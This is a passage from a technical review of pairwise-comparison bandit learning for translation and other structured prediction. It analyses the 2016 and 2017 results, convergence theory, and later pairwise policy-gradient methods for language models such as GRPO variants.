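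The table shows how many steps each method took to reach its best result on the development set. For pairs, the last column is twice the number of steps because each step shows two outputs.

| Setting | Expected loss | Cross-entropy | Pairs | Outputs shown in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, hypergraph | 370,000 | 281,000 | 115,000 | 230,000 |
| Translation, 5,000 candidates | 3.8 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
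| Noun-phrase chunking | 7.5 million | 5.9 million | 4.7 million | 9.4 million |
| Text classification | 2.0 million | 1.1 million | 0.5 million | 1.0 million |
| Handwriting | 14.4 million | 37.9 million | 9.3 million | 18.6 million |

Learning from pairs took the fewest steps in four settings and tied with cross-entropy in the fifth. It needed the fewest outputs only for hypergraph translation and, narrowly, text classification, and it needed the most of the three methods for chunking. Which count matters depends on what takes the judge's time. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy had described feedback on two outputs as taking twice as much effort as feedback on one. That is about right if the judge spends most of the time reading, but it overstates the difference if deciding on a score takes longer.

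The pair method's translation results are more impressive than its step counts suggest, because it received only a single yes or no at each step, while the other two methods received a BLEU score. Binary feedback gave better translations than continuous feedback, though continuous feedback worked better for chunking.

Step sizes complicate the comparison because the researchers tuned them separately for each method. For hypergraph translation, the pair method's step size was ten times that of expected loss and a hundred times that of cross-entropy, which may explain some of its speed there. Longer steps cannot explain all of the results, because in text classification the pair method was four times as fast as expected loss with a step size less than a fifth as large. Sokolov and colleagues attribute the speed mainly to the low variance of the pair method's gradient estimates.

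One reviewer doubted that people could ever supply so much feedback. For hypergraph translation, the amount is large but not absurd. Training took 115,000 steps on 38,350 sentences, which is three judgements per sentence, each on a newly drawn pair. At ten seconds per judgement, this would take about 320 hours, which many users could share. The doubt is justified for chunking, where 4.7 million steps on 7,936 sentences would require people to judge each sentence almost 600 times.

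### How good the results were

| Setting and measure | Full supervision | Expected loss | Cross-entropy | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, hypergraph (BLEU points, higher is better) | 28.31 | 26.67 | 27.13 | 27.33 |
| Translation, 5,000 candidates (BLEU points, higher is better) | 28.41 | 26.89 | 27.63 | 27.45 |
| Noun-phrase chunking (F1, higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.923 | 0.891 | 0.914 |
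| Text classification (error, lower is better) | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.083 |
| Handwriting (error, lower is better) | 0.099 | 0.261 | 0.257 | 0.332 |

Before adaptation, the hypergraph system scored 26.51 BLEU on news commentary. Tuning on reference translations raised this to 28.31. Training on yes-or-no judgements of sampled pairs closed 46% of that gap, compared with 34% for cross-entropy and 9% for expected loss. With the list of 5,000 candidates, training on pairs closed 62% of the gap and cross-entropy closed 69%.

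Outside translation, the pair method did worse. It misclassified 8.3% of news stories, compared with 3.1% for expected loss, and misread 33.2% of handwritten letters, compared with 26.1%. These results also weaken the case for its speed. The step counts measure how long each method took to reach its own best result, so a method that stops improving early, at a worse level, looks fast. Hypergraph translation is the only setting where the pair method was both the fastest and the best.

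The reversed model may explain the poor result in text classification. A story has one correct category, so the loss is 1 only if the first draw is wrong and the second is correct. Suppose the model gives the correct category and one wrong category a score of 5 each, and the other two a score of 0. The first draw is then wrong about half the time, but the second, which comes from the reversed model, is almost never correct because the correct category has a high score. The pair objective is therefore only 0.0017, while the expected loss for single outputs is still 0.50. Further training on pairs can barely lower the objective, even though the model scores a wrong category as high as the correct one.

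The same thing can happen with handwriting once the model's ordinary readings are better than those it ranks lowest. The problem may be smaller in translation because BLEU differs between almost any two candidates and correlates only loosely with the system's scores, so the lower-ranked translation often has the higher BLEU.

### One distribution for ranking and for sampling

Another reviewer objected to the pair distribution because the model's parameters determine both how outputs rank and which pairs the judge sees. The reviewer thought they should determine only the ranking.

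The two roles cannot be separated with this objective. The judgement on a given pair does not depend on w, so if a fixed sampler chose the pairs, J would be the same for every w and its gradient would be zero. The model learns its ranking only by changing which pairs it is likely to draw. This is valid because the proof of unbiasedness differentiates those probabilities. But the text classification example shows that the reviewer's concern matters in practice, because the model can lower its loss by making the informative pairs rare, without learning to rank them correctly.

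Separating the two roles requires a loss that contains the model's own scores, such as the Bradley-Terry loss. A pair then gives feedback on the model's ranking no matter how the pair was chosen. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) use such a loss in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They treat the sampling probabilities as constants when computing the gradient.

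One of the samplers studied by Shi and colleagues nevertheless closely resembles the 2016 pair distribution. It draws one answer in proportion to exp(r) and the other in proportion to exp(−r), where r is the answer's hidden score. It also includes uniformly drawn pairs, so that the two leading candidates are still compared occasionally. Since r is unknown in practice, another version uses the model's current estimate of it. Shi and colleagues proved that with exact gradients the combined sampler converges quadratically, meaning that each step roughly squares the error, up to a constant factor. Uniform sampling alone only shrinks the error by a roughly constant factor per step. Single judgements can provide only noisy gradients, and with these the combined sampler is also only guaranteed to shrink the error by a constant factor per step, until the error reaches the level of the noise. Drawing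 one output from a reversed model can therefore be useful even when the sampler plays no part in the ranking.

The same reviewer complained that nothing in the method prevents circular preferences. The judgements can be circular, but the model can't learn circular preferences from them because it gives each output a single score. BLEU also gives each output a single score, so circular judgements were not possible in the translation experiments.

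## How fast the 2016 method converges

The pair method took the fewest steps in four of its five tests in 2016, although standard theory gives it a slower rate than cross-entropy minimization. The slower rate comes from a theorem in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) about how many noisy gradient steps are enough to reach a nearly flat point of a non-convex objective. The theorem also covers problems in which the parameters determine what the algorithm samples, as the weights do in the pair method, and Sokolov and colleagues applied it unchanged.

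### The assumptions

The objective J must have a lower bound. The pair objective averages losses between 0 and 1, so it cannot fall below 0, and the gap D between its starting value and 0 is at most 1.

The gradient must be L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance. The estimate s must be unbiased, as the proof for the pair method showed, and its variance must stay below a fixed number σ².

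One reviewer asked Sokolov and colleagues to derive the variance bound explicitly. For the pair method, the bound follows if the feature list φ(y) of any output has length at most R. The loss is at most 1, so s is never longer than f − m, the difference between the sampled pair's features and the average pair's. The average of ‖f − m‖² is the variance of f. Because the two outputs are drawn independently, this equals the variance of φ(a) plus the variance of φ(b). Neither exceeds R², so σ² is at most 2R². The same reasoning applied to the second derivatives of J shows that L is also at most 2R². Neither bound depends on the number of features, whereas rates for zeroth-order methods do.

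Cross-entropy updates in the translation experiment can be up to 200 times as long, so the same argument gives a much weaker bound, σ² ≤ 40,000R². The theorem also does not strictly apply, because cross-entropy's probability floor biases the estimate.

### From one step to a bound

If the gradient is L-Lipschitz, then for any change v in the weights

J(w + v) ≤ J(w) + ∇J(w)·v + (L/2)‖v‖².

The first two terms on the right are the straight-line prediction, and the last is the most by which curvature can push J above it. A training step sets v = −γs. Averaged over the random draw, ∇J·s equals ‖∇J‖², because s is unbiased, and ‖s‖² equals ‖∇J‖² plus the variance. Therefore

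average J after the step ≤ J(w) − γ(1 − Lγ/2)‖∇J(w)‖² + Lγ²σ²/2.

If γ is at most 1/L, the bracket is at least 1/2. Each step then lowers J by at least (γ/2)‖∇J‖² on average, minus a penalty of at most Lγ²σ²/2 for noise. Over T steps J cannot fall by more than D in total. Adding up the steps and dividing by γT/2 gives

average squared gradient over the T steps ≤ 2D/(γT) + Lγσ².

A large step size shrinks the first term and a small one shrinks the second. To bring the sum down to a target ε, set γ = ε/(2Lσ²), which makes the second term ε/2. The first term is also ε/2 once

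T = 8DLσ²/ε².

This is the 1/ε² iteration complexity. For γ to be at most 1/L, ε must be at most 2σ². If L, σ² and D are all 1 and the target ε is 0.01, then γ is 0.005 and T is 80,000. Halving the target to 0.005 quadruples T to 320,000. With exact gradients, σ² would be zero, γ could be 1, and reaching the original target would take 200 steps, 400 times fewer than with noise.

The paper gives a complexity proportional to L, but Sokolov and colleagues wrote L² on their poster. The two agree because Ghadimi and Lan measure the starting gap as 2D/L, and treating that quantity as a constant leaves out a factor of 1/L.

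### What a small gradient guarantees

The bound limits an average over all steps, so it need not hold for the last step. Ghadimi and Lan therefore return the weights from a randomly chosen step, for which the expected squared gradient equals that average. An unlucky choice can still give a much larger gradient, so they run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the smallest estimated gradient. Each run has at least an even chance of returning weights whose squared gradient is below twice the bound, so the chance that none of seven independent runs does so is at most 1 in 128. For a system that learns from its users, however, every extra run needs a new set of judgements. Sokolov and colleagues instead kept the weights that scored best on development data, which is sensible but not covered by the theorem.

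More importantly, the gradient can be small even when the model is bad. In the earlier example with three outputs, the confidently wrong model with weight −5 has an objective of 0.9999, close to the maximum of 1, yet its squared gradient is only 7 × 10⁻⁸, which would easily meet a target of 0.01.

Later work has found conditions under which policy gradient, the reinforcement-learning name for updates like those of expected loss minimization, reaches the best output. For a model with linear features and a single input, *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) shows that a key requirement is that some weighting of the features puts the outputs in the same order as their rewards. The weights need not predict the rewards. The three-output example meets this condition because its one feature increases with quality, so the problem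 there is slow convergence. A translation system has to handle thousands of sentences with one set of weights, which is harder than the single-input case the theory covers.

### The faster rate for strongly convex objectives

An objective is strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as the parabola (λ/2)‖w‖², for some positive λ. It then has a single minimum, and a small gradient means that the objective is close to it:

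J(w) − J(minimum) ≤ ‖∇J(w)‖²/(2λ).

The number of noisy steps needed to come within ε of the minimum then grows at best as 1/ε, so halving ε doubles the steps. With convexity alone, Ghadimi and Lan's method still needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, but the guarantee is better because ε then measures how far the objective is from its minimum.

Cross-entropy is convex, and adding (λ/2)‖w‖² makes it strongly convex. But Sokolov and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁶ in the tuned runs. With λ that small, a squared gradient of 0.01 guarantees only that the objective is within 5,000 of its minimum. The fast rate also requires step sizes that decrease during training, and they used a constant step size. The reviewer who asked for the variance bound objected to this, and Sokolov and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that the runs measure convergence to a point near the optimum. The theoretical advantage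 of cross-entropy was therefore slight in these experiments.

### The measured constants

Sokolov and colleagues suggested that L and σ² explain the surprising result, since T grows in proportion to both. They estimated these constants in extra runs for translation with the hypergraph and for noun-phrase chunking, using a step size of 10⁻⁶ for every method and averaging each figure over three runs.

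| Task and method | Squared gradient | L | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, cross-entropy | 3.04 | 0.54 | 35 |
| Translation, expected loss | 0.02 | 1.63 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Translation, pairs, binary | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.08 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Translation, pairs, continuous | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.10 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chunking, cross-entropy | 4.20 | 1.60 | 4.88 |
| Chunking, expected loss | 0.0012 | 1.16 | 0.01 |
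| Chunking, pairs, binary | 0.0008 | 1.33 | 0.004 |
| Chunking, pairs, continuous | 0.0060 | 1.11 | 0.03 |

For translation, the two versions of the pair method have the two lowest values in every column. For chunking, binary pairs have a lower variance than expected loss but a higher L. Continuous pairs, which finished first in the tuned chunking experiment, have about three times the variance and five times the squared gradient of expected loss, so low variance cannot explain why pairs beat expected loss on chunking.

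We can also check the bound against the tuned step counts. If D and ε are the same for all methods, T is proportional to L times the variance. On translation, expected loss should then take about 170 times as many steps as binary pairs, and cross-entropy about 6 million times as many. The actual ratios were 3.2 and 2.4, so cross-entropy finished before expected loss, although by this calculation it should have taken 37,000 times as long. On translation, the constants correctly predict that binary pairs converge fastest, but they are almost useless for predicting by how much.

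One reason is that the objectives have different scales. Multiplying an objective by 10 multiplies L by 10 and both the variance and the squared gradient by 100, but with a step size one-tenth as large, training passes through exactly the same weights. The cross-entropy objective adds up the gains of all candidates instead of averaging them, which makes these values large for a reason unrelated to how well it learns. Continuous feedback makes them smaller. If the second translation is better by 0.1, the step is a tenth as long as with binary feedback, and its squared length is a hundredth as large. On translation, continuous pairs had a squared gradient about 28,000 times smaller than binary pairs, but binary feedback produced the better translations.

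The estimates also include the step size, because the researchers multiplied every gradient by it before measuring. The step size was the same for all methods, so this does not affect the comparison between them, but the table's values can't go straight into the formula for T. The "squared gradient" is the squared length of a single noisy estimate at the last step, which on average equals the true squared gradient plus the variance.

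### Was one step size fair?

Another reviewer asked why the step size was 10⁻⁶ and whether three runs were enough. The step size matters because 10⁻⁶ was best for cross-entropy in the tuned experiments, while the pair method did best with 10⁻⁴.

Multiplying the number of steps by the step size gives a rough measure of how far training had gone. On translation, the tuned pair method needed 115,000 steps of size 10⁻⁴, a total of 11.5. The run used for the table had 767,000 steps of size 10⁻⁶, a total of 0.77, or one-fifteenth as much. On chunking, the total was less than one-hundredth of the tuned run's. By this measure, the pair method was still near its starting point when the researchers recorded its gradient. A small gradient there is better evidence of a flat starting region than of how quickly the method converges. By contrast, cross-entropy training on translation had gone more than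 twice as far as it needed to.

Sokolov and colleagues answered that they found similar relations between the methods with the tuned step sizes, but they did not give the figures, which would be better evidence than the table. If the underlying gradients had stayed the same, switching to the tuned step sizes would have raised the scaled squared gradient of binary pairs on translation 10,000-fold, from 0.00029 to 2.9, close to the 3.04 for cross-entropy. For pairs to stay far ahead, their gradients must have shrunk during training, as they should when a method converges.

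It is therefore plausible, but not established, that low variance can outweigh convexity in translation. Evidence from recommendation systems favours objectives that are easier to optimise. Aouali and Sakhi (2025), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, trained recommenders that choose among 60,000 films, 200,000 video streams or a million books. Some were trained to maximise an estimate of the expected reward, and others a weighted log-likelihood, which, like cross-entropy, has no flat stretches away from the optimum when the model is log-linear. The log-likelihoods estimated rewards much less accurately but produced better recommenders on all three datasets, and they were far less sensitive to batch size and step-size schedule.

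The two results can both be right, because convexity helps when it does not require unstable weights. Aouali and Sakhi learned from a fixed log of past recommendations, so each example kept the same weight throughout training. In the 2016 method, the weight is one divided by the model's current probability, which changes at every step and is least reliable at the start.

### One good output among many

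Another reviewer raised the more basic problem that the formula for T does not appear to include the size of the output space. If a single input has a huge number of possible outputs and only one is good, the algorithm might need an enormous number of draws to find it.

Suppose one of N outputs is good, the rest are equally bad, and the model's weights all start at zero. Both outputs of a pair are then uniform draws. The judge rates the first output as worse only if it is bad and the second is good, which happens with probability (N − 1)/N², or about once in N pairs. All other pairs leave the weights unchanged. With 5,000 outputs, there is an 82% chance that the weights are still zero after the first 1,000 judgements.

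The exact gradient at the start is the difference between the average feature list and the good output's feature list, divided by N. If the distance between those two lists is 1, the squared gradient is 1/N², which is 0.01 for ten outputs and 4 × 10⁻⁸ for 5,000. The method can therefore meet the target in the example above before it receives any judgements. The size of the output space affects T through ε, because ε must be smaller than 1/N² to require any progress, and T grows as ε shrinks.

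The value of the pair objective is also misleading. It starts at about 1/N, or 0.0002, which is close to its minimum of 0, although 99.98% of the model's outputs are bad. The expected loss for single outputs reflects this by starting at 0.9998, but its gradient is just as small. The cross-entropy gradient does not shrink with N, because it divides by the probability 1/N and so multiplies the rare useful step by N. The useful draw still comes only once in N steps, so the gradient estimates have high variance.

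Recent theory confirms that such starts are slow. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that when only one of K outputs is rewarded and training starts from a uniform distribution, gradient ascent on the expected reward can remain stuck for a number of steps proportional to K, even with exact gradients. Aouali and Sakhi add that the number of poor local optima can grow exponentially with K.

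For sequences, K grows exponentially with length. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, studied a log-linear model that builds its output symbol by symbol and receives feedback only on whether the whole sequence is correct. If the starting model produces the correct sequence with probability α, the number of sequences to check grows roughly as 1/α. If the model starts out uniform, that number is exponential in sequence length. They proved that no other algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case with the same feedback.

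A simulation used sequences of 128 symbols from a vocabulary of 32, which allows about 10¹⁹³ sequences. For 4 of the 32 types of input, the starting model gave the correct sequence a probability below 10⁻¹². After 4,000 updates, each based on 1,024 samples, the model still almost never produced the correct sequence for those 4 types. Checking the sequence after every symbol solved the problem, because the number of checks then grows with the length times the vocabulary size, here 4,096.

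### Trained starts and graded feedback

Prior training can make good outputs common enough for a model to find. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce a particular film quote, rewarding them only when the quote was exactly right. A model that initially produced the quote 3.52% of the time reached 99.9%. One that started at 0.48% reached only 10.0%, and one that never produced the quote in 10,000 samples still never did after training. The models differed in size, but when they were first trained on the quote so that they started between 8% and 43%, all of them exceeded 92% after training with the reward.

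The pair method benefits less directly from the trained start because, as in text classification, the reversed model rarely draws an output that the original model already ranks highly. In translation, the trained start helped mainly by providing sensible candidates of varying quality. Training then only had to adjust a ranking already within two BLEU points of the fully supervised system.

Graded feedback helps more than the starting point does. A judge can usually tell which of two bad translations is worse, whereas the one-good-output example treats all bad outputs as equal. If all outputs differ in quality, the judge prefers the second output in almost half of all uniformly drawn pairs, no matter how many outputs there are. Chunking could therefore start from zero weights even though a sentence has exponentially many possible labellings, because a partly correct labelling beats an entirely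 wrong one.

Clay and colleagues found the same benefit when they gave partial credit. The model that had stalled at 10% on the film quote reached nearly 50% when the reward depended on the number of character edits between its output and the quote. On a competition mathematics problem, rewards for intermediate steps raised another model's success rate from 3.9% to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% when they rewarded only the final answer.

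Partial credit does not always teach a model to solve a problem. Clay and colleagues first trained the mathematics model to avoid the correct answer. Rewards for intermediate steps then raised its average reward, but it never answered correctly. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that denser rewards also failed on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Adding easier problems to the training data worked, without changing the algorithm.

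Training can also stall when a model puts nearly all its probability on one kind of outcome. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves that the gradient then shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the others, so a model that has learned to give up on almost every question gets almost no gradient toward answering again. Mei (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, shows that leaving such a state can take exponentially long, partly because updates from other bad outputs reinforce the dominant one. Mei's remedy weights each update by how much better than average the output was, multiplied by how improbable it was. With this weighting, the escape time in the single-input case grows only logarithmically with the initial probability ratio.

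The gradient is also small when all the likely outputs receive nearly the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the rewards. If that variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer, even when the scores rank every output correctly. Binary comparisons avoid part of this problem, because a slightly better output counts as much as a far better one. That may be why binary feedback worked better than continuous feedback for translation, where the simulated judge never made a mistake on close pairs. Human judges do make such mistakes, which would reduce the advantage with real users.

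## Carrying the method over to neural translation (2017)

The 2016 pair method used a log-linear model, which scores whole translations, whereas a neural translation network builds a sentence word by word. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) adapted the method to such a network in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. At each position, their network gives every word in a 30,000-word vocabulary a score o and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(o). The probability of a sentence is the product of its words' probabilities.

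### What goes wrong when every word is reversed

The obvious counterpart to the reversed model of 2016 flips the sign of every word's score o, so that a word's probability is proportional to exp(−o). Kreutzer and colleagues call the normal distribution p⁺ and the reversed one p⁻. At each position, p⁻ reverses p⁺'s ranking of the words, but this does not reverse the ranking of whole sentences.

Suppose a network has two choices at each of two positions. It starts with "the" 60% of the time and "a" 40%. After "the", it picks "house" or "home" with equal probability, and after "a" it picks "house" 70% of the time. With only two choices, reversing the distribution at a position swaps their probabilities.

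| Translation | Probability under p⁺ | Probability under p⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| the house | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| the home | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| a house | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| a home | 0.12 | 0.42 |

"The house" is more probable than "a house" under both distributions. The log-linear model avoids this because it divides the scores of all translations by the same total. The network instead divides by a separate total at each position, which depends on the preceding words.

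The reversed distribution also produces nonsense. If five words fit at some position and 29,995 do not, p⁻ gives nearly all its probability to words that do not fit. Kreutzer and colleagues found that sentences made entirely of such words were neither fluent nor related to the source. The 2016 method avoided this problem because its reversed model sampled from translations that the system had already scored as plausible.

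### One reversed word per sentence

Their repair reverses a single word in the second translation:

1. Choose a position i at random.
2. Build the greedy translation, which takes the most probable word at each position. Its words serve as the history for every draw below.
3. Draw each word of the first translation, a, from p⁺.
4. Draw each word of the second translation, b, from p⁺ as well, except at position i, where the word comes from p⁻.
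5. Obtain the judgement Δ(a, b), compute s = Δ(a, b) · (∇log p(a) + ∇log p(b)), and replace the network's parameters θ with θ − γs.

Here log p(b) is the sum of log p⁺ for the ordinary words and log p⁻ for the reversed one. Binary feedback works as it did in 2016. Continuous feedback is now the signed difference in quality, so the network also learns from pairs it has ordered correctly.

The paper writes the probability of a pair as p⁺(a) · p⁻(b), which Kreutzer acknowledges in her thesis is no longer a proper probability distribution. The algorithm samples pairs from a different distribution, which is proper. For a fixed position i, the probability of a pair is the product of the probabilities of its words, and these products add up to one over all possible pairs. The full distribution is the average of these distributions over all positions i. By the same proof as in 2016, s is an unbiased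 estimate of the gradient of the expected loss under this average.

Under that objective, the network draws each word as if the preceding words were the greedy ones, so the fifth word of a translation doesn't depend on the fourth word actually drawn. Even the first translation is therefore not an ordinary sample from the network. The objective also jumps whenever a parameter change alters the greedy translation, which violates the smoothness assumption in Ghadimi and Lan's convergence theorem.

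A bigger problem is that most words carry almost no information about quality. The ordinary words in both translations come from the same distribution, so making a good word more likely at an ordinary position improves both translations equally. If quality were a sum over words, then with continuous feedback the gradients from these positions would cancel on average. Only the reversed position would provide a learning signal, and the other words would add noise. Real translation scores also depend on word combinations, so the cancellation is not exact.

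### Antithetic variates and the average-reward baseline

Kreutzer and colleagues suggested that the pair update reduces variance in the way antithetic variates do. This technique averages two estimates, X₁ and X₂, of the same quantity:

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ¼ (Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + 2 Cov(X₁, X₂)).

If the two estimates each have a variance of 1 and are independent, their average has a variance of 0.5. If their correlation is −0.8, the variance of the average falls to 0.1. The top and bottom faces of a die are the extreme case. Each averages 3.5 over many rolls, but they always add up to 7, so their average is exactly 3.5 on every roll.

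The pair update is antithetic only if its two halves estimate the same quantity and tend to err in opposite directions. Kreutzer and colleagues name ∇log p⁺(a) and ∇log p⁻(b) as the two estimates and say that the interpretation holds "under certain assumptions", which they do not list. The published algorithm lacks the necessary negative correlation because it draws the two translations of a given sentence independently, so the covariance of these two gradients is zero. Reversing the ranking changes which words are likely, but the draws remain independent. Multiplying both gradients by the same judgement makes them dependent, but does not guarantee a negative covariance.

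*Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) describes a truly antithetic design for models that process images and text. The design adds random noise to the model's internal state for one answer and the opposite noise for another. When the rewards are averaged, effects that change sign with the noise cancel. The paper notes that this could hurt training if the model learns from the spread of rewards.

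For learning from single translations, Kreutzer and colleagues tested another way to reduce variance, an average-reward baseline. The learner subtracts the average of all past rewards from the current one. If a translation scores 0.1 and the average so far is 0.3, the reward becomes −0.2 and the network moves away from that translation. Without the baseline, the network would take a small step towards it. Subtracting a constant does not bias the gradient estimate, because ∇log p averages to zero over the model's own outputs. The baseline compares each score with the network's past performance, so the judge needs to read only one translation.

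### Results on news and TED talks

The researchers trained a French-to-English network on 1.6 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament and then adapted it to news commentary (40,000 sentences) or TED talks (153,000). They simulated feedback with a score similar to BLEU that takes the lower of precision and recall over matching word sequences. The single-output method was expected loss minimization. They dropped cross-entropy minimization, the third method of 2016, because it divides by the probability of a whole translation, which is tiny in a neural network. Kreutzer reports that when this probability was given a minimum high enough to keep the updates stable, the minimum applied to every example, which made the method equivalent to expected loss minimization.

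The table shows how much training each method needed to reach its best validation result, and its gain in BLEU points over the unadapted network. Training is measured in sentences, which the network processed in batches of 20. The ranges cover different ways of handling words outside the vocabulary.

| Method | News: sentences | News: gain | TED: sentences | TED: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, binary | 14,000–22,000 | 1.40–1.72 | 14,000–69,000 | 0.20–0.26 |
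| Pairs, continuous | 8,000–12,000 | 1.43–1.79 | 9,000–55,000 | 0.24–0.26 |
| Single outputs | 317,000–543,000 | 2.33–2.89 | 831,000–1.1 million | 4.18–5.18 |
| Single outputs with baseline | 531,000–755,000 | 3.47–4.08 | 644,000–742,000 | 5.85–5.89 |

On news, further training on reference translations improved the version that splits rare words into parts by 6.11 points. Training on pairs achieved at most 29% of that gain, compared with 47% for single outputs and 67% for single outputs with the baseline. Continuous pairs also received numerical feedback but did hardly better than binary pairs, so the coarseness of yes-or-no answers does not explain the difference.

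### Stopping early is not the same as learning fast

Kreutzer and colleagues describe the pair method as 10 to 100 times faster than the single-output method. But, as in 2016, they counted training only up to each method's best validation result, which makes a method that stalls early look fast. A fairer test would count the sentences the single-output method needs to gain the same 1.79 points, but they published only each method's best result.

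The TED results suggest that the pair method barely changed the networks. On the original parliamentary test, the networks trained on pairs stayed within 0.04 BLEU points of their starting scores, while those trained on single outputs lost between 1.8 and 2.2 points. This stability is useful when a system must keep working in its old domain, but here the networks trained on pairs had learned almost nothing about the new one.

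The step sizes support the same conclusion. The best step size was 10⁻⁵ for single outputs, 10⁻⁶ for pairs on news and 10⁻⁷ for pairs on TED talks. The optimizer, Adam, rescales gradients so that each update moves a parameter by roughly the step size at most. Multiplying the step size by the number of updates therefore gives a rough limit on how far training could move a parameter. This limit was 160 to 680 times as large for single-output training as for pair training on news, and 1,200 to 12,000 times as large on TED talks. Smaller steps normally make training take longer, but tuning still favoured them for pairs, and performance still peaked early. This suggests that noise in the pair updates soon outweighed what the network was learning.

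The slightly perturbed negatives may be one source of that noise. In a 25-word translation, a word in the middle belongs to only 10 of the 94 sequences of one to four words, so a single reversed word has a limited effect on the score, which random differences among the other 24 words can easily outweigh. The reversed word is also usually one the network would almost never choose, so learning that it is bad changes little. The useful cases, in which the network has ranked a good word near the bottom, are rare.

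### Two ordinary samples and a reward difference

Later methods for language models dropped the reversed draw. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, start from the expected reward of a single output, whose gradient is the average of r(a) · ∇log p(a). Subtracting the model's average reward as a baseline leaves this gradient unchanged. The average is unknown, but the reward of a second, independently drawn output b is an unbiased estimate of it. Since either output can serve as the other's baseline, they average the two versions:

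g = ½ (r(a) − r(b)) · (∇log p(a) − ∇log p(b)).

A step along g makes the better output more likely and the worse one less likely. Two ordinary draws gave no information about quality under the 2016 objective. They do here because the objective is now the reward of a single output and the second gradient has a minus sign. In the earlier example with three outputs and a starting weight of 0, six of the nine possible draws now move the weight, all in the right direction, whereas only three moved it with the binary loss of 2016.

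The reward usually comes from a model trained on human comparisons, whose scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt. This zero point cancels out in r(a) − r(b), the difference between the rewards for two answers to the same prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm at the time, is sensitive to the zero point because it trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network has to learn the zero point too. In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 judged the pairwise method's answers better than PPO's 57.0% of the time.

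The formula also works with a single human judgement in place of the reward difference, so it needs no reward model. The judgement is +1 if the judge prefers a and −1 if the judge prefers b, and g then estimates the direction that makes new outputs more likely to beat the current model's.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which the baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. With two responses, this gives the formula above. GPT-4 compared each method's outputs with human-written summaries and with the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset. The table shows how often it preferred the method's output.

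| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Two responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| Four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The first row uses the same kind of baseline that worked best in 2017. A second response to the same prompt is a better baseline because it reflects how hard that prompt is, but it requires generating twice as many responses. Going from two responses to four raised the average win rate by only 0.6 points.

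Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models on problems with checkable answers, typically samples larger groups of answers and divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cut the group from 16 answers to two. If one answer is right and the other wrong, they get weights of +1 and −1. Otherwise both get zero. This kept 98.1% of the performance with 12.5% of the answers and 21% of the training time. The average of two rewards is a crude baseline, but its errors average out. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a right answer has a wrong partner with probability 1 − p, so its average weight is 1 − p, exactly its advantage over the true average reward. Many pairs are wasted on hard problems, however. At a success rate of 10%, only 18% of pairs contain one right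 and one wrong answer.

The paper attributes the low variance to a positive correlation between the gradients of right and wrong answers, which would make the gradients partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. This explanation has the same weakness as the antithetic one, because two independent answers to the same prompt have uncorrelated gradients. The baseline explains the low variance more convincingly.

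Larger groups can be understood as many pairs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping of updates, the GRPO gradient is a positively weighted average over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer. *LamPO* (2026) changes those weights by multiplying each reward difference by a factor that depends on which answer is more likely under the model. When the worse answer is more likely, most of the update lowers its probability, and little of it raises the probability of the better one.

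Other methods changed the source of the comparison. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, compare each sampled answer with a fixed reference answer and use the estimated probability of winning as the reward. This brings back the need for reference answers, which learning from sampled pairs had removed. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) has a judge model compare sampled answers with one another, in both orders to reduce position bias. For eight answers, comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 judgements, while comparing seven of them with a single pivot answer takes 14.

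With a fixed computing budget, a second answer to one prompt means one fewer prompt in the batch. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared equal-sized batches with one and eight answers per prompt, using equally good baselines for both, and found that the gradient variance was consistently higher with eight. The paper therefore estimates the baseline from the model's internal states, so that one answer per prompt can be enough, as with the best method of 2017.

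## Tuning a search engine by comparing two settings

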